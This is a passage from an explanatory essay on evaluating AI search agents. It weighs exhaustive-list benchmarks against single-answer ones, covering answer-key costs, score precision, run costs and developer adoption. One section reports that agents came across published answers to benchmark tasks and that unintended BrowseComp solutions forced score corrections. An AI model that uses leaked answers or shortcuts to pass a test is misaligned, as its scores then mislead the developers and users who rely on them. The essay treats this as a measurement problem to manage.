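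For the bookshop question, the builder could get a better sample by choosing a few places at random and finding every bookshop in each, on foot if necessary. Obscure shops would then appear in about their true proportion. The builder would also have a complete key for those places, so any other shop the agent listed there would be wrong, and the builder could measure precision too. But the shops would come in clusters, which makes 50 of them less informative than 50 chosen independently. The method also only works for lists that divide neatly into small areas or periods.

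### Lists from official registers

A question writer can get a complete answer key with little work when an official body has already compiled the list. Many DeepSearchQA questions rely on such sources, including the World Bank, Statistics Canada and the US road safety agency. Jeong likewise chose sets with clear boundaries for Ko-WideSearch, such as the teams in a league or the winners of an election. With automatic grading, the main expense is running the agents. A full run of 228 tables with GPT-5.5 costs about $200, or $0.87 per table.

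The risk is that one page already holds the whole answer, so the agent only has to find and copy it. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* describes this as outsourcing the enumeration to the search engine. It argues that WideSearch's scale guards against this, because search engines rarely return 10,000 results on one page.

Jeong's results suggest that a table's length alone has little effect on how much of it agents get right. Averaged over the agents, the share of correct rows was about 35% for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31% for those with 16 to 30, and 35% for longer ones. Many of the longest tables were sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically. The academic papers in ScholarQuest had no ready-made lists, and Pan and colleagues found that recall fell steadily as the number of correct papers to find grew.

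It is also hard to tell from a question whether a single page answers it. A language model that saw only the structure of Jeong's questions got this right about 72% of the time. Jeong therefore had an agent open the best list page for each table and check whether it had every column. The page had every column for 27 tables, and GPT-5.5 had a Row-F1 of 75.1% on those, compared with 50.8% on the other 201. All 27 were in the easiest of the three difficulty levels, so the gap isn't entirely due to having everything on one page.

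Even in the other 201 tables, one page may list every member of the set, with only the details elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 got the members essentially right in 82% of all the tables but completed only 16% without an error. For an agent this strong, Ko-WideSearch mostly tests filling in details and is no longer a demanding test of coverage.

Combining several registers makes it less likely that one page has the answer. One DeepSearchQA question asks which Canadian provinces and territories had more than 30 small population centers, a growing economy and an Aboriginal identity population above 50,000 in 2016. The agent needs three sets of figures, all from Statistics Canada. But Canada has only 13 provinces and territories, so the agent can list every candidate from memory and is finished once it has checked all 13.

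A harder version would combine two registers with thousands of entries each, such as licensed care homes and companies fined for safety violations. If the names in both registers matched, the writer could combine them with a short program and get a complete answer key in minutes. An agent that can download both files and run code could do the same with almost no searching.

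## The case for and against adding exhaustive-answer benchmarks

The debate over exhaustive-answer benchmarks is about whether developers should routinely test complete lists as well as single answers, and how much weight the results deserve. It isn't about replacing the single-answer format, which even Gupta and colleagues, who want many more tests of complete lists, describe as a "valuable scaffold".

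### How often people want complete lists

Wong and colleagues say that their analysis of real user queries revealed a "common and critical" kind of request that existing benchmarks didn't test properly. In one of their tasks, someone applying for a master's degree in civil engineering asks for the minimum grade point average at every Ivy League university and every member of Australia's Group of Eight. An answer that covers 11 of those 16 universities leaves the applicant to look up the other five.

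WideSearch shows that requests for exhaustive answers exist, but not how common they are, because its annotators selected queries that suited large tables.

A company that runs a search agent could fairly easily measure the share of requests that call for exhaustive answers by having people label a random sample. With 1,000 requests and a true share of around 20%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Until somebody publishes such a count, the claim that these requests are "common" rests on Wong and colleagues' own reading of the queries.

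Google's evidence is weaker. Haas and Basu Mallick write that financial firms use Gemini Deep Research early in due diligence to gather market signals, competitor analysis and compliance risks, and that Axiom Bio, which predicts drug toxicity, uses it to search biomedical literature. Omissions could do harm in both jobs, but these examples come from a product announcement, and the customers may not be asking for complete lists.

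A related complaint is that single-answer questions are unlike anything people ask. Gupta and colleagues write that existing benchmarks are either saturated or "too contrived to represent real-world user needs". The complaint has some merit. People do try to identify a half-remembered TV character, but they don't usually make their clues vaguer on purpose, as some benchmark writers do.

Questions that ask for a list can be contrived too, and DeepSearchQA has some that are. One starts with eight games consoles and asks which sold more than 100 million units, weren't handheld and had a 32-bit processor, and then which of their makers had assets above 1.76 trillion yen in March 2010. Another asks in which years from 2020 to 2023 Nvidia's share price grew by more than 125% while US GDP grew by more than 2.5%.

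A contrived question can still measure something useful. Opticians learn a lot from asking patients to read rows of unrelated letters, though nobody needs to do that in daily life. The realism of single-answer questions therefore matters less than whether doing well on them shows that an agent has the skills to produce a complete list.

### What single-answer questions reward

Gupta and colleagues argue that the single-answer format gives developers an incentive to build agents that search for one obscure fact, when many users need exhaustive research. They call this mismatch the "Comprehensiveness Gap".

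Wei's "verifier's law" could explain such a gap, although he wasn't writing about lists. According to the law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If short answers are the easiest to reward, agents will get much more practice at recognizing a sufficient answer than at judging whether a list is finished.

The best argument against adding exhaustive-answer benchmarks is that single-answer questions already require skills that an agent also needs to compile a list. To identify Plastic Man from a set of clues, for example, an agent has to propose candidates, reject those that fail a clue and keep searching. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a system trained on a mixture of short answers and tables produced better tables than one trained on tables alone.

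Scores on DeepSearchQA have also risen quickly. The best F1 at launch was 81.9%. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 93.1%. Anthropic reported that figure itself, and nobody had independently verified any of the site's six scores for the benchmark. The rise could mean that general improvements also help models produce lists, or that developers started working on lists once a benchmark measured them. The second explanation would support adding more such benchmarks.

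The case for adding exhaustive-answer benchmarks is stronger if they rank agents differently from short-answer ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* model page lists BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA scores for five large models. GPT-5.2 is first on BrowseComp with 65.8% and third on DeepSearchQA with 71.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on BrowseComp with 37.0% but second on DeepSearchQA with 76.1%. The rank correlation across the five models is 0.1, close to the 0.16 for the nine small systems that Xu and colleagues tested. Five models is a very small sample, and the results might differ with other tools. Still, a buyer who saw only the BrowseComp scores would have ranked Opus 4.5 last for exhaustive search too.

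### Gaps that the user can't see

Users can catch a wrong item on an agent's list by opening its source, but a missing item has no source to open. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a request for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024. If there were 45 and the agent returned 38, the user would see 38 genuine trials and no sign of the other seven. A review of the vaccines' side effects based on that list would omit the same seven trials.

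One argument against adding exhaustive-answer benchmarks is that many people don't need complete lists. A stronger one is that users can't tell from a benchmark score whether a particular list is complete, even if they know that the agent's lists are complete three quarters of the time.

A score on an exhaustive-answer benchmark helps the user decide whether to check an agent's lists for missing items. Suppose that a thorough check costs $200 and always finds what is missing, while an unnoticed gap costs $1,000. Checking is worthwhile if more than 20% of the agent's lists have gaps. On DeepSearchQA, about 24% of Gemini Deep Research Agent's replies missed at least one correct item, so checking its lists would be worthwhile. If an agent left gaps in only 10% of its lists, checking would cost twice as much as it saved on average. The user could make this calculation only for lists similar to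 those in the benchmark, and couldn't make it from a BrowseComp score.

### Keys, leaks and upkeep

The most serious objection to exhaustive-answer benchmarks is the work needed to build their answer keys. Two independent passes over WideSearch's 200 tables would take about 932 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $46,600, or $233 per table, not including the time to resolve disagreements between the passes.

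Some researchers who favor wide searches have given up on complete answer keys for their hardest tasks. *Table-as-Search* (2026), which treats long searches as filling in a table, calls a complete key for such tasks "computationally infeasible" and instead asks agents for a fixed number of items, such as 30 candidates. Experts verify a set of reference answers, keep a list of known false positives, and update the key over time. This makes the task practical to grade, but an agent that finds 30 of 300 possible candidates can get full marks, so the task no longer tests completeness.

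Replacing leaked answers adds to the work of maintaining an exhaustive-answer benchmark. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 200 tasks each from BrowseComp and WideSearch. The run records show that the agent came across published answers to 31 of the BrowseComp tasks and 33 of the WideSearch tasks. The two benchmarks leak at about the same rate, but a leaked WideSearch table is much harder to replace than a leaked BrowseComp answer. Two passes over 33 new tables would take about 154 hours.

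Single-answer benchmarks need upkeep too. Anthropic had to correct its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding more unintended solutions, and audits of BrowseComp have found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The cost of an answer key per team also falls as more teams use it. If 100 teams test their agents on WideSearch, the $46,600 cost of its key comes to $466 per team.

But a team can't do this work just once, because web pages change and answer keys leak. Gupta and colleagues accept that DeepSearchQA will need periodic manual review. All this is a good reason to keep the number of exhaustive tasks small and to choose ones with stable, well-documented answers, but not to leave them out entirely.

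### Whether list scores are noisier

WideSearch has 200 tasks and BrowseComp has 1,266, so WideSearch's strict success scores are less precise. Partial credit offsets some of this difference by making each task more informative.

Let $x$ be an agent's score on one task, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let $\mu$ be its average over all tasks. For any number in that range, $x^2$ is no larger than $x$, so

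$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = E[x^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

The right-hand side is the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average, so F1 can never vary more from task to task than such a score. It varies less whenever some lists earn partial credit.

For example, suppose an agent averages 0.80 on both kinds of benchmark. The standard deviation of its pass-or-fail scores is 0.40. If the standard deviation of its F1 scores is 0.25, the standard errors are:

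| Tasks | Pass or fail | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 512 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,266 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

On these assumptions, 200 lists give as precise an average as 512 single-answer questions, though a less precise one than the full BrowseComp set. Partial credit also does not correct the errors caused by an incomplete answer key or a judge that rejects correct cells.

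Differences in how people run the tests affect scores far more than either. When Kaggle, which hosts the DeepSearchQA leaderboard, tested Claude Opus 4.5 for Gupta and colleagues, 24.0% of the model's replies were fully correct and its F1 was 40.2%. Moonshot AI's table gives the same model 76.1%. The sampling margin for 900 questions is about three points, so chance can't explain the gap. The most likely causes are different search tools and limits.

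Single-answer scores also depend on the setup. In Moonshot AI's table, Opus 4.5 scores 37.0% on BrowseComp without context management, which controls how much of the agent's earlier work stays in the model's input, and 57.8% with it. Differences in setup are a reason to distrust comparisons between developers on both kinds of benchmark.

### Skill, patience and budget

A skeptic could argue that a large table may mainly measure how long an agent keeps going and how much somebody is willing to pay for it, since Wong and colleagues themselves call wide searches "more repetitive than cognitively complex". Results on DeepSearchQA also support this view. Gemini Deep Research Agent got many more questions fully right with eight attempts than with one, and Haas and Basu Mallick report significant gains from letting it run more searches and reasoning steps.

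But extra computing helps with single answers too. Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2.5 both alone and as a "swarm" that divides the work among several copies:

| Setup | BrowseComp | WideSearch item F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| One agent with context management | 74.9% | – |
| Swarm | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The swarm gained 17.8 points on BrowseComp and only 6.3 on WideSearch. Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from not overfilling the model's context, because a single agent that managed its context was only 3.5 points behind the swarm. Either way, the table doesn't support the idea that budget matters only for lists. We can't tell from it how much processing and memory each extra point took, because, as *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* points out, Moonshot AI didn't disclose how much the copies used.

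More effort doesn't reliably produce better results, either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left the model's accuracy the same or lowered it. Those benchmarks don't focus on complete lists, so the finding may not apply to exhaustive answers. But Kimi K2 also produced very few perfect tables on WideSearch, even with 128 attempts at each task.

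Users also want persistence. Someone who needs all 533 concerts would rather have an agent that keeps going than a clever one that stops at 200. Budget becomes a problem when one agent has $20 to spend on a task and another has $1, and the scores are published without those figures.

A benchmark can limit how much work each agent does. Jeong gives every agent 30 iterations and one attempt per table. An agent can make several searches in one iteration, so the amount of searching can still vary widely, and a limit in tokens or dollars would be stricter. Alternatively, a benchmark can publish each agent's cost beside its score. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and draw a line, the Pareto frontier, through the agents that offer the best accuracy at a given price. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. An agent well below the line may have a high score, but a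 user could get the same accuracy for less money.

### What it costs to run an agent

Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard, part of the same project as Kapoor and colleagues' paper, lists 23 runs on 165 GAIA questions. The runs cost between $4.97 and $1,686.07 each.

The more expensive runs weren't always more accurate. An agent using OpenAI's o4-mini got 58.2% of the questions right for $73.26, while one using Claude Opus 4 got 57.6% right for $1,686.07, 23 times as much. The most accurate agent, also using Claude Opus 4, scored 64.9% for $665.89, and one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122.49.

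All these runs used models that are now old, and Princeton University's *HAL* team has paused adding new ones, according to its website. At October 2026 prices, a full run of *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, cost $130 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $328 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $514 with Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's list prices are half of Opus 5.5's, but about 911,000 of its input tokens per attempt were billed at the full input price, compared with 3,000 for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's input was billed at the rates for stored text.

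Liu, Mao and colleagues ran the same agent with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on BrowseComp and WideSearch. This makes their cost comparison fairer than one between GAIA and a list benchmark, which would mostly measure the difference between models. The last column shows their averages scaled up to the full size of each benchmark.

| Benchmark and setup | Time per task | Cost per task | Full benchmark |
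|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, built-in search | 473 seconds | $0.143 | $181 |
| WideSearch, built-in search | 767 seconds | $0.186 | $37 |
| BrowseComp, searches run by programs | 330 seconds | $0.091 | $115 |
| WideSearch, searches run by programs | 540 seconds | $0.163 | $33 |

With built-in search, producing a table took 62% longer than finding a single answer and cost 30% more. When the agent wrote programs, a table cost 79% more, because the programs reduced costs more on BrowseComp, the single-answer benchmark, than on the table tasks. These costs exclude grading and outside search fees. Each task also had a 30-minute limit, which may have cut off some of the longest tables.

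Even so, all of WideSearch costs about a fifth as much to run as all of BrowseComp, because it has far fewer tasks. Stronger models cost more. Jeong paid $0.87 per table for GPT-5.5 on Ko-WideSearch, but 200 tables at that price would cost only $174. The price of running agents is therefore a poor argument against exhaustive-answer benchmarks. At the assumed $50 an hour, making WideSearch's answer key would cost about as much as 1,250 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and built-in search.

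### Which developers report them

Wei predicted in July 2025 that benchmarks would "struggle to become popular" if they lacked objective truth, fast and scalable checking, or low noise. If exhaustive-answer benchmarks don't meet those conditions, Wei's prediction implies that developers will mostly ignore them.

At least four haven't:

- **Google** published DeepSearchQA scores alongside BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam when it released its new Gemini Deep Research agent in December 2025. Since Google built the benchmark, this says little about adoption.
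- **Anthropic** has reported DeepSearchQA for several models. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, lists BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA scores for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the system card for Opus 5 covers both benchmarks too.
- **Moonshot AI** reported BrowseComp, WideSearch and DeepSearchQA side by side for Kimi K2.5.
- **Alibaba** appears on LLM Stats' WideSearch leaderboard, where its Qwen3.6 Plus had the third-highest score in June 2026.

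At that point, LLM Stats listed only six models on DeepSearchQA and eight on WideSearch. But competitors of Google and ByteDance had chosen to report results on benchmarks that those companies built, which is reasonable evidence that the competitors found them useful.

Researchers have also started using exhaustive-answer benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested A-MapReduce on WideSearch, DeepWideSearch and three other benchmarks. *WebSwarm* (2026), which coordinates teams of search agents, used WideSearch, DeepWideSearch and all 373 GISA tasks. For DeepWideSearch, it reported only the scores for the finished tables, omitting the intermediate measures as "highly unreliable".

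That choice fits Wei's prediction fairly well, as does the success of WideSearch and DeepSearchQA. Developers can check results on these benchmarks quickly and at scale because someone else has already made the answer keys and a program with a model judge does the grading. The benchmarks fall short mainly on noise. Preparing a complete answer key makes a task easier to verify, so by Wei's argument, the people who make and maintain the keys should have more trouble than the people who use them.

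Developers who report the same benchmark don't always report the same measure. The 66.1% in Google's announcement matches the share of fully correct replies in Gupta and colleagues' results, while the 91.3% that longform.social lists for Claude Opus 4.6 is an F1 score. Google's agent had an F1 of 81.9%, so the gap on the same measure is about nine points, compared with 25 between the two reported figures.

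The WideSearch leaderboard has a similar problem. It lists Kimi K2.5 at 79.0%, ahead of Qwen3.6 Plus at 74.3%, but the Kimi score comes from an agent swarm. A single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 72.7%, which would have placed it behind Qwen. Both Kimi scores are item F1, which gives credit for partly correct tables. At WideSearch's launch, every agent's strict success rate, which counts only tables without errors, was far below its item F1. An agent can therefore have an F1 in the seventies even if a large majority of its tables contain errors.

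### What a mixed suite would contain

A mixed suite would use single-answer questions for most tasks and list questions for what single answers can't measure. GISA is the closest existing example, but only 22 of its 373 questions have a single answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on those 22 is 63.6%, with a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large for a useful comparison between formats.

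A more balanced suite might look like this. The task counts are illustrative, and the standard errors assume 50% accuracy on single answers and a standard deviation of 0.25 for F1.

| Part | Tasks | Main scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 500 | Accuracy, share of questions not attempted | 2.2 points |
| Sets of 5 to 100 items | 200 | Precision, recall, F1, share of sets with nothing missing | 1.8 points for F1 |
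| Large tables | 50 | Row F1, item F1, strict success, share of unreadable replies | 3.5 points for item F1 |

A full run with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $118 at Liu, Mao and colleagues' rates for built-in search, if each set cost as much as a table. Two passes over the 50 tables would take around 233 hours if the tables were as large as WideSearch's. Many of the sets could come from official registers, but some should require searching many pages.

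Some of the single-answer questions could come from the same answer keys as the exhaustive questions, which would help show why an agent missed an item in a way that two benchmarks on unrelated topics can't. For instance, a complete list of mRNA vaccine trials could supply one question that asks for all of them and another that gives clues to one obscure trial. The agent would answer the two in separate sessions. If it finds the obscure trial from the clues but leaves it off the list, it was able to find the trial and the failure was one of coverage. If it misses the trial both times, the page may be hard to find.

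The suite should report single-answer and exhaustive-answer scores separately, because an overall average hides the difference the suite is meant to measure. An agent that scores 90% on single answers and 50% on sets has the same average as one that scores 70% on both, but they suit different users. The suite should also list the search tools, the number of agents working together, the spending limit and the actual cost per task with each result, since any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

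Finally, the suite needs a rule for tasks whose answers have leaked. Liu, Mao and colleagues removed a task from both sides of their comparison if either setup had come across its answer. This left 169 of the 200 BrowseComp tasks and, after they dropped one more for a technical fault, 166 of the 200 WideSearch tasks. The rule keeps the comparison fair, but the suite shrinks as more of its answers appear online. Its maintainers would have to keep spare tasks with finished answer keys in reserve, which for the table tasks means paying for keys that go unused until a leak happens.
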